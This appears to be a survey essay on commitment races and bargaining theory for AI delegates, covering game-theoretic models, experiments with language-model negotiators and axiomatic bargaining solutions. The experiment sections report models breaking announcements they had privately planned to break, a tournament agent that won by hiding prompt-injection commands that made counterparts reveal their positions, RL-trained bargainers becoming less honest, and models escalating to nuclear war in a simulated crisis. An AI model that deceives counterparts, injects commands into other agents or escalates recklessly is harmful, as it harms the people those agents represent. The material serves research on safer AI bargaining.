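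Dutta shows that in every equilibrium the two sides agree, within some maximum time, on a division that leaves nothing over. Neither side backs down in these equilibria. A side that expected to accept 40% would do better to demand 40% at the start and avoid the cost of conceding, so any delay ends when both sides make compatible demands in a later round. If the two sides know each other well enough to drop any plan that both would like to replace, they agree at once. As the cost of conceding rises without limit, only one division remains possible under this condition, and it depends on how patient the two sides are and how their costs compare.

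Crawford's bargainers learn their costs privately, while Dutta's know each other's costs from the start and can always make new demands. Which model better fits a dispute between AI delegates depends on how their principals built them. If the principals can change a delegate's settings after a clash, even if they lose something by doing so, the clash may only delay a deal. If the delegate is a trained successor that nobody can alter, there is no next round in which to make new demands. Dutta's result also assumes that the two sides are in equilibrium, so that each correctly anticipates what the other will do, but it does not explain how they come to do so.

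People sometimes choose compatible demands even when they can't take a commitment back. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they disagreed, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both people started by simultaneously choosing a binding minimum for themselves. Any two minimums that add up to 12 can be an equilibrium if the proposer's is at least 2, and a stricter analysis predicts that the responder will claim 10. Both sides mostly chose about half instead. In the late rounds, they lost almost no money to disagreement, less than in the version without commitments, where responders often rejected small offers.

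The experiment is evidence against the view that simultaneous, irrevocable commitments must end in conflict. But the participants were dividing a small sum of money with an obvious midpoint, and they could learn over several rounds with different partners. Two AI systems with different claims to a resource might have no obvious midpoint and only one attempt.

### Thinking less and committing sooner

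The advantage of committing first can also discourage a side from thinking before it commits. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even one designed to exploit it, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the one that commits later.

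"First" here refers to what each agent knows, not when it acts. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. It could learn this just by thinking, if it understands the other agent well enough to predict the commitment. It then has the same reason to yield as if it had seen the commitment being made, so thinking more can weaken its bargaining position.

With the Chicken payoffs, committing immediately can be better than waiting to learn more. Suppose A can commit now or spend a day studying B, and thinks there is a 10% chance that B has already committed. Committing now is worth 3.6, as before. If A waits, it will know by the end of the day whether B has committed. A will then swerve and get 1 if B has, or commit safely and get 5 if B hasn't. If A thinks a B that hasn't yet committed will do so during the day with probability s, waiting is worth 4.6 - 3.6s.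 This is less than 3.6 if s is above about 28%, in which case A should commit without studying B first. B can make the same calculation, so the more likely each side thinks the other is to commit soon, the more reason it has to commit immediately.

The agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain individually by committing earlier. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and their joint winnings grow as long as neither stops, but each gains by stopping just before the other. In one of his examples, two AIs commit early to punishing bullying, then go to war years later because they define bullying slightly differently.

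Agents with accurate beliefs would not always rush to commit. If A thinks there is more than a 2/7 chance that B has already committed, A should wait, even if B is certain to commit that day if it hasn't already. The risk of incompatible commitments is greatest when each agent expects the other to commit later than it will, and agents that have thought little about each other are more likely to make that mistake.

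One objection is that capable agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit before they have finished thinking, so they may not yet be wise in the relevant ways. Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI might bind itself simply by changing its code, prove this to others more easily than a person could, and have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He grants that in ordinary, low-stakes dealings, concern for reputation is usually enough to stop agents from giving in to bullies, and he is not certain that the problem is large.

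### Do updateless policies remove the problem?

One proposed solution is to use an updateless agent, which chooses in advance how to respond to anything it might learn, not only to threats. It picks the policy that looks best according to its prior (its beliefs before it learns anything) and follows that policy even if a different action later looks better. Suppose A's policy is to share with anyone willing to share and to dare against anyone committed to daring. If B can foresee this, it gains nothing by committing first, and A has no reason to avoid learning about B.

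Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this moves the conflict to an earlier stage. In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, objects that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear information, because it reacts to each fact as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but argues that they must decide in advance which of their actions should depend on what they learn. If A lets its action depend on B's commitments, it can avoid a crash but B can exploit it, while ignoring those commitments prevents the exploitation but risks a crash. Soto argues that no rule settles this choice independently of the agent's prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

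In Chicken, two agents with A's policy would share the resource and get 3 each. But if B's prior was that most agents give way to a firm commitment, B may have adopted a policy of always daring, which looked best under that prior. When the two meet, A dares because B is bound to dare, and both get -9 even though each has followed its policy perfectly. Updateless policies can let both agents share, with neither able to gain by binding itself, but they do not ensure that the agents choose compatible policies.

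According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid such waste. Soto replies that intelligence may not help here as it does with other problems. As a system becomes more capable, it gets better at beating humans at the board game Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. More capable bargainers will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to win a little more at the other's expense. The first ability might outgrow the second, but Soto says this assumption needs its own argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise warns that agents at any level of ability might make incompatible demands because they have different priors or reason differently with limited computing power.

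Another commenter proposes a compromise in which agents respond normally to the results of their own reasoning but stay updateless about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, which should make the race much less intense. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between reasoning and observation. He worries more that some agents would reject the compromise because they could gain by exploiting those that adopted it. He would adopt it if everyone else did, but he thinks this unlikely because agents may commit before their beliefs have had time to converge. The commenter accepts that the compromise would lose some value in unusual cases, but considers this better than the confusion of being updateless about logic.

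### A model that does not assume equilibrium

Crawford, Ellingsen and Miettinen, Abreu and Gul, and Dutta all look for equilibria. DiGiovanni's model in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. It also allows them to commit at different times, gain new abilities along the way and use different theories of rational choice.

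Two agents, Alice and Bob, each end up with a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The bargaining begins at time T, when each knows which program the other has committed to. It ends when they agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob. The choices that lead to a clash can come well before T, while the agents are still uncertain about each other. In this earlier phase, each can do three kinds of thing:

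- It can commit to limits on its program and try to show them to the other agent, who may learn of them only after a delay.
- It can open or close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, such as a server run by a third party that both trust.
- It can prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

A commitment may be partial. Alice might hand her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put a strong norm of impartiality into a model specification that others can audit. A partial commitment lets her protect her position early and decide the details when she knows more. In the 60% example, the agents fixed an exact demand as soon as they could. They might have avoided the clash by ruling out only very low offers at first and choosing their demands later.

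An agent that is not yet ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet prove she will follow. Bob might meanwhile bind himself to a high demand, expecting her to learn of it and give way. If Alice visibly closes the channel, his commitment can't influence her, so he has less reason to make it. But Bob can do the same, and DiGiovanni notes the risk that if both close their channels and also commit, neither will learn of the clash until it is too late to respond.

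DiGiovanni presents the model as a starting point. It has only two agents, so it leaves out reputation. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, and it gives no probability of conflict. In a follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, he argues that some common ways of framing bargaining problems are confused, and proposes looking for mechanistic explanations of how agents fail to coordinate their demands.

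### Why promising to back down can backfire

An agent could try to avoid disaster by promising to back down if the demands clash. DiGiovanni gives a simple example of a program that Alice could use to exploit such a promise from Bob. The program demands everything if it can prove that Bob would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least 50%, and fights if they disagree. Bob would get nothing if he had made the promise, but half the resource if he held firm at 50%.

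Even a chance that one side will back down encourages the other to demand more. In Chicken, A should dare if it thinks the probability that B will dare is below 1/6. Suppose that if both dare, B notices the clash in time and swerves with probability b. The threshold becomes 1/(6 - 7b). If B backs down from half of all clashes, A should dare unless it thinks B is more than 40% likely to dare. If B backs down from more than 5/7 of them, A should dare even if B is certain to do so. B's willingness to swerve makes a clash less likely to end in a crash, but it also gives A more reason to dare. If B dares for the same reason, and A is less likely to back down than B believes, they may still crash.

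The promise is safer if it depends on a matching promise from the other side. Suppose both agents are bound to split the resource evenly after a clash. If both then dare by demanding 60%, each still ends up with half, for a payoff of 3 instead of -9. Later work on renegotiation between programs develops this idea. But each agent would prefer a fallback that gives it 60%, so they could make incompatible commitments about the fallback too.

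## How language-model delegates behave when they bargain and threaten

Crawford, Dutta and DiGiovanni ask what bargainers would do if they could bind themselves. Researchers can now also watch AI delegates bargain by having language models play games, haggle over goods and manage simulated crises against each other.

Two delegates' commitments can clash only if the delegates can bind themselves. Most of these experiments have let delegates state commitments but not enforce them, so a delegate that announces a demand can drop it in its next message.

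### Announcements in repeated games

Language models cooperate readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that defected at different rates. All three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. The survey reports the opposite for coordination games. In one of these, Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, so one of them has to give way.

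*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Chicken under the name Snowdrift. Two agents play ten rounds, with 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, background story and treatment. In one treatment, the agents exchange non-binding messages before each round. The messages stabilise play, but play is also stable when the same agent dares every round.

The payoffs in this experiment match those in the two firms' table, except that each player gets 0 from a crash instead of -9. Because a crash is much less bad, a player should dare unless it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to dare, compared with 1/6 in the firms' game. An announcement therefore has to be far more believable to make the other player swerve.

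Models often fail to do what they announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-shot games, with groups of different sizes and every combination of public announcements. The models broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models did so without saying they were breaking a promise.

Breaking a promise can benefit both sides. If both firms in Chicken have announced that they will dare, a firm that swerves instead raises its own payoff from -9 to 1 and the other's from -9 to 5. Shi and colleagues call this a "win-win" deviation and distinguish it from selfish, altruistic and sabotaging ones. The 56.6% figure includes all four kinds, so it doesn't show how often a model that has announced a tough demand will stick to it.

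In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Agents that broke their announcements had mostly planned to do so. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan. Each model's honesty varied with the game, and the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

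Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk. Payoff gaps between them appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In Chicken, this mismatch could cause a crash. If A announces that it will dare and means it, but B takes the announcement for cheap talk and dares as well, both get -9. Only A would have committed itself, and the crash would happen because B did not believe the commitment.

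### What tougher prompts and stronger models gain

The largest experiment on prompts is a tournament by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. Their first report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the later published version. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any consistent difference between agents came from their prompts.

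Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but took a smaller share of each. Agents with dominant prompts took a larger share of each deal but created less joint value, and they were no more likely to reach agreement. These are correlations, and the prompts differed in many other ways. The results also come from a single small model from 2024.

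Negotiations often ended without a deal. Even the agent with the best combined score, whose deal rate was among the highest in the tournament, reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. But the instructions allowed agents to walk away, and an agent that walks away from a poor offer has not necessarily committed itself to a demand.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages, and its counterparts followed them and revealed their bargaining positions. If B can override the prompt given to A's delegate in this way, that prompt is no more binding than a contract that B can pay a third party to cancel.

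In Project Deal, Anthropic varied the model instead of the prompt. It ran four markets with the same 69 employees, one of them real, and in two of the four each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rather than the larger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the mean price was about $20. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Haiku users did not notice the disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as Opus users did.

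Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or to its price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. This seems to conflict with the tournament's results, perhaps because the tournament's participants rewrote and tested their prompts in order to win, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in an interview of under ten minutes. Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect, because there were so few participants and they chose their own style.

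In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between models. They paired nine models as buyers and sellers in about 20,000 negotiations, covering 50 products and five buyer budgets. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles and GPT-3.5 the worst. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

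A seller that holds out for a high price may lose the sale. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale in this experiment, but closed so few deals that several models with lower margins earned more overall. o3 also closed fewer deals than average at every budget. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal overstates how often bargaining failed, because the lowest budget was 20% below the wholesale cost. No deal was permissible at that budget, so delegates were right to refuse.

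In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), by contrast, o3 captured a large share of the gains and also had a high deal rate. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded enough to close. Its success presumably depended on being free to lower its price, because a seller committed to that opening price would have lost many of those sales. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller. It captured about 73% of the available gains when it reached a deal, but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%.

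Stronger models may not always gain at the other side's expense. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between a model's size and its negotiating score. The supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* links capability to efficiency and reliability, which can benefit both sides. When delegates haggle over the price of a single item, though, the other side loses every dollar that the better delegate gains.

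*MERIT Feedback* also finds that models except GPT-4o-mini reach agreement more often with models from their own series than with others. This may be because models with similar training have similar expectations about who should give way, which would make miscoordination less likely.

Training can change how delegates bargain more deeply than a prompt does. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the value they obtained in bargaining. The models became stronger bargainers but less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they bargained aggressively rather than settling on a cooperative midpoint, which favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents got. Commitment models would lead one to expect the lower total, but in a clash of commitments both sides would have lost, whereas here the seller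 came out ahead.

### How models respond to leverage and threats

A threat should work better on a delegate that has more to lose from disagreement. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested whether models account for such differences, using six scenarios that varied each side's alternatives to a deal and the time pressure it faced. Across the scenarios, models opened with extreme offers regardless of the strength of their position, and they conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. In Chicken, a delegate that behaved this way would hold out longer when a crash was worse for it, although it should give way sooner.

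Few experiments expose a delegate to explicit threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* does so to study how to redirect the threats, which is a separate question. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), agents that refused a request after a threat usually called the threat coercive and wrote that it did not affect their assessment.

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, and the action did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

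No model chose any of the eight available concessions. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In Chicken, a firm that dared against an opponent with the same 25% chance of swerving would have an expected payoff of -5.5, when it could have had 3 by sharing.

The game's rules explain some of this. After each turn, the side that has escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction ends the game only if both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. At every lower level, a side loses ground by conceding and holds it by matching its opponent. Payne compares the structure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of that game, a side whose opponent is about to defect does better by defecting too, whereas in Chicken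 it does better by giving way. The refusal to concede is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than it would be in Chicken.

The briefings also encouraged risk. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and one scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings, whichever side they played. Their results also depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline, as their records against each other show:

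| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage of that. When there was a deadline, its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Testing it only in the open-ended games would have given a badly wrong picture of how it bargains under time pressure. But each record comes from only four to eight games, and because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario's story.

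The public signals were not commitments. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent could take its signals as the least it might do, but could not rely on them as promises of restraint. A model's signal also could not influence the other side's move that turn, because the other side saw it only on the following turn.

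In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns against Gemini. On the next turn it signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose one, and a random accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war. The final signal was accurate but came too late for Gemini to respond. Payne presents this as a surprise attack by a model that had built a reputation for restraint.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended the game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two pairs played different scenarios, so the difference may be due to the model, the scenario or both. Either way, credibility alone did not determine the outcome. It also matters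 what each side promises, because a credible promise of restraint invites pressure and two sides that credibly promise to escalate may both do so.

### Clashing commitments or simpler failures

Many of the failures in these experiments were plain errors. Zhu and colleagues found buyers that exceeded their budgets, sellers that accepted less than the wholesale cost, and buyers that offered more than the retail price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a delegate that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user wanted to spend $500. Delegates with large budgets also tended to settle early and concede too much, although they faced no threat and had been told to get the lowest possible price.

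Zhu and colleagues also saw delegates stuck in long exchanges that ended without a deal. These look more like a clash, as do the deadlocks in *DPBench* between agents that claimed resources at the same time. But the agents had not bound themselves in either case, and deadlock can also result from poor reasoning or misunderstanding. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) offers a way to tell such causes apart, in a game where two agents that claim too much can both end up with nothing. Its main labels cover problems such as abandoned agreements and mistaken beliefs about the other agent, and it tags threats separately. Its example of a threat amounts to a threat to dare in Chicken, since an agent says it will take all of a resource, and so ruin both sides, unless the other leaves it what it wants.

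Newer models may make fewer errors than the ones tested. Of those, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 from the end of that year. *Used Car Salesbots?* includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. None of the negotiation or crisis experiments covers the stronger models released since the summer of 2026. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models quickly, and called for tests of whether the same patterns persist in them.

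So far, the evidence mainly shows broken announcements, needless concessions, mistakes about money, and escalation in a game that rewards it, rather than the clash of commitments that theory predicts. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because the delegates could almost never make an irrevocable commitment. A direct test would let two delegates bind themselves irrevocably in a game with Chicken's payoffs, and vary how long each commitment takes to reach the other side. If the theory is right, crashes should become more common as the delay grows.

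## Bargaining solutions and how threats change them

Two delegates would never make incompatible demands if both used the same rule to work out each side's share. Economists call such a rule a bargaining solution. It applies to a bargaining problem, which consists of a disagreement point and the feasible payoffs, which are all the pairs of payoffs the two sides could reach together. In Chicken, the firms can reach the four cells of the table and, by agreeing to a lottery, any weighted average of them. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with corners at (-9, -9), (5, 1) and (1, 5). The efficient pairs lie on the edge where the payoffs add up to 6. If the disagreement point is the crash, both firms gain from every deal on that edge, and a bargaining solution selects one of those deals.

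### The Nash solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash listed properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should have, and proved that only one rule has them all. There are four axioms:

- The rule selects an efficient deal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same payoff.
- The choice of deal does not depend on the units in which either side measures its payoffs. Multiplying one side's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.
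- If some deals become unavailable but the selected deal and the disagreement point remain, the rule still selects the same deal. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The rule that satisfies all four is the Nash solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If disagreement gives A and B the payoffs dA and dB, the solution is the feasible pair (x, y) that maximises (x - dA)(y - dB), among pairs that leave neither side worse off than disagreement. In the original Chicken it is (3, 3), where each firm gains 12 and the product is 144. At (5, 1) the gains are 14 and 10, and the product is 140.

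Suppose B keeps a small backup cluster, so that a crash gives it -3 instead of -9. The other three cells stay the same, and the disagreement point becomes (-9, -3). Suppose also that the firms cannot pay each other, so no deal can give either more than 5.

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| (1, 5) | 10 | 8 | 80 |

If A gets x, B gets 6 - x, and the product of their gains is (x + 9)(9 - x), or 81 - x². This falls as x rises from 1 to 5, so the Nash solution is (1, 5), B's best possible deal. The product responds to percentage changes in each gain, and moving from (3, 3) to (1, 5) raises B's gain by a third while lowering A's by only a sixth.

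The axioms lead to the same answer without the formula. Since units do not matter, we can divide A's gains by 10 and B's by 8. The gains at (1, 5) become 1 and 1, and those at (5, 1) become 1.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.9. No feasible pair of rescaled gains adds up to more than 2. If the firms could reach every pair that adds up to 2 or less, the problem would be symmetric, and the first two axioms would require a gain of 1 each. Many of those pairs are not available, but by the fourth axiom, removing them does not change the solution.

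### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Critics of the Nash solution have mostly attacked the fourth axiom. If B could keep more of the machines when it gives way, (5, 1) in the original table would become (5, 2.5). Whatever A got, B could then get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution would move from (3, 3) to (5, 2.5), where the product is 161, so the improvement in B's options would leave B worse off.

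Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky ruled this out in 1975 by replacing the fourth axiom with a monotonicity axiom. If a change lets B get more for a given payoff to A, and leaves the most that A could get unchanged, then B must not end up worse off. The same holds with the roles exchanged. The resulting rule selects the efficient deal that gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is the most each could gain from any deal the other would prefer to disagreement. In the example with (5, 2.5), each firm gets about 3.46, so B benefits from its better options.

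In the original Chicken, each firm's largest possible gain is 14, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also (3, 3). In the asymmetric version, A could gain at most 14, by going from -9 to 5, and B could gain at most 8, by going from -3 to 5. If each gets the same fraction t of its largest gain, A's payoff is -9 + 14t and B's is -3 + 8t. These add up to 6 when t is 9/11, which gives A about 2.45 and B about 3.55.

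This rule has its own drawback, because removing deals that nobody would have chosen can change its solution. If the asymmetric game lost every deal that gives A more than 3, A's largest possible gain would drop from 14 to 12 and the solution would move to (1.8, 4.2), while the Nash solution would stay at (1, 5). Under this rule, B would therefore have a reason to rule out such deals before the talks began.

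### When threats set the disagreement point

Both calculations assume the firms will crash if the talks fail, but they crash only if both dare. Either firm could plan to do something else, and its plan affects what the other can expect from disagreement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to cover these plans. Each player first commits to a threat, the action it will take if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then receive the Nash solution for that point.

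In Chicken, if the threats lead to payoffs dA and dB, the product of gains is largest when A gets 3 + (dA - dB)/2 and B gets the rest of the total of 6. If the formula gives A less than 1 or more than 5, A gets 1 or 5 instead. The table shows the agreement for each pair of threats.

| Threats | Agreement, original game | Agreement, asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (3, 3) | (1, 5) |
| A dares, B swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
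| A swerves, B dares | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

In the original game, each firm does better by threatening to dare, whatever the other threatens, so both make that threat and agree on (3, 3). Choosing threats doesn't raise a selection problem like the one in Chicken, because every agreement divides the same total of 6, so the firms' interests at this stage are directly opposed. In the asymmetric game, B still does better by threatening to dare. A then gets 1 whatever it threatens, and the agreement is (1, 5).

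B gains without carrying out its threat, because A's payoff depends on the difference between dA and dB. Each point by which a crash would hurt A more than B is worth half a point to B. If B's backup cluster had raised B's crash payoff only to -7, the agreement would have been (2, 4). Lowering A's crash payoff from -9 to -11 instead would have had the same effect. Both firms therefore have a reason to spend money on withstanding a conflict, or on making it worse for the other side, even if they are certain to agree.

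This result qualifies Schelling's argument that a threat can work even if it would hurt the threatener as much as the target. Schelling assumed that only the threatener commits. In Nash's theory both sides commit, and a threat helps the side making it only if it would hurt the other side more.

The theory also assumes that threats are binding, although B would rather swerve than crash if talks broke down. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off version.

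### The cooperative-competitive value

If the two sides can make payments to each other, there is a simpler way to compute the result of Nash's theory. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split every cell of a payoff table into two parts. The shared part gives each player the average of the two payoffs. The competitive part is what remains, and is always a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other. For the asymmetric Chicken, the split is as follows:

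| | Payoffs | Shared part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (-9, -3) | (-6, -6) | (-3, 3) |
| A dares, B swerves | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, -2) |
| A swerves, B dares | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (-2, 2) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the sum of the solutions to the two parts. In the shared part, the firms can get at most (3, 3). In the competitive part, B does better by daring, whatever A does, and A then limits its loss to 2 by swerving, which gives (-2, 2). The total is (1, 5). In the original Chicken, the solution to the competitive part is (0, 0), so the coco value is (3, 3).

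Kalai and Kalai prove that this is the only rule with a certain list of properties. They also prove that it coincides with several earlier theories of bargaining under threat, including Nash's, when side payments are possible and both sides know the payoffs. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) adds that a computer can find the value quickly even for large tables. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula for more than two players. Such a rule is meant to recommend one agreement. Kalai and Kalai note that games in which players can sign contracts have many equilibria, as the folk theorems show, and that theory should then pick one of them as a focal point.

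The coco value does not reward threats that would hurt the threatener more than the target. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, only the first player has a choice. It can accept a payoff of 2 for each player or reduce the second player's payoff to 0. If doing so leaves the first player's own payoff unchanged, the coco value is (3, 1). If it would greatly lower the first player's payoff, the coco value is (2, 2), although some rival rules would still give the first player 3.

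The coco value also does not reward a player for giving up options. Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours who share a lawn that only one of them needs to water. Whoever waters gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if neither waters, both get nothing. The coco value is 3 each, with the neighbour who waters receiving a payment of 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the value is still 3 each. If it instead became 5 for the neighbour who can no longer water and 1 for the other, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Similarly, in the original Chicken game, A gets 3 under the coco value even if it has made itself unable to swerve.

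Kalai and Kalai accept that this is not always the natural answer. If the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second just enjoys looking at it, a demand for payment may seem unfair. The rule is also not self-enforcing, because their arbitration procedure has one equilibrium in which both players accept the ruling and another in which they refuse arbitration and play the original game.

The players may also disagree about how a conflict would go. Kalai and Kalai consider two wrestlers who would both earn more by staging a show than by fighting in earnest. They suggest that the wrestlers first fight a private bout to decide who pays whom. The payments then reflect the wrestlers' true chances, even if each was sure that he would win.

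### Limiting the reward for cruelty

Under the coco value, a player gains a lot from a threat that would harm it little and the other player a lot. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, points out that a player who acquires an option it doesn't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. In Chicken with side payments, suppose B gets a button that lowers A's payoff by 4 without affecting B's own. The coco value moves from (3, 3) to (1, 5), even though B never presses it. If everyone adopted the coco value, everyone would have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other.

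According to Diffractor, the threats are profitable because each side knows that the other will split any gain from agreement evenly, starting from the payoffs the threats would produce. So each side picks a threat for its effect on the split, and would regret the choice if the talks failed. Diffractor first suggests using an equilibrium of the game as the disagreement point, so that neither side would want to change its action after a breakdown. But the split then depends on which equilibrium is used, a difficulty the post acknowledges in general terms. In Chicken, if the fallback is the mixed equilibrium, an even split of the gains leads to (3, 3). If the fallback is A daring and B swerving, the payoffs are already (5, 1) and there are no gains to split. The firms would have to solve the equilibrium selection problem before they could use the rule.

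Diffractor's later proposal on LessWrong, the ROSE value, avoids this by imagining that a coin toss decides who moves first. The first player commits to an action. It expects the second player to choose the reply that is best for the second player, and pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total payoff instead. The first player keeps the rest of that total. Each player's ROSE value is the average of its payoffs from moving first and moving second.

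If A moves first in Chicken, it dares. B's best reply is to swerve, which gives B 1 and already produces the largest total, so A keeps 5 and pays nothing. If B moves first, the payoffs are reversed, so each firm averages 3 across the two orders. The same is true in the asymmetric game, because the crash is never anyone's best reply and its payoffs don't enter the calculation. B's button doesn't change the result either, because it would lower the total and A's best-reply payoff by the same amount, leaving B with nothing extra.

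The next table compares the two rules, starting from the original Chicken with side payments allowed and making one change at a time.

| Change to the game | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| B's crash payoff rises to -3 | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| B can lower A's payoff by 4 at no cost | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| A can no longer swerve | (3, 3) | (5, 1) |

The last row shows a drawback of the ROSE value, which is that it can reward a delegate for losing an option. If A cannot swerve, A gets 5 whoever moves first, because B's best reply is to swerve and B can gain nothing by threatening to crash. Diffractor considers this right, at least for a car that was built without a steering wheel, since any sensible opponent would get out of its way. But the formula does not depend on how A lost the option. If delegates expected the ROSE value to decide their agreement, each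 would have a reason to bind itself before the other did, as in a commitment race. The coco value removes that incentive but gives delegates a reason to acquire better weapons.

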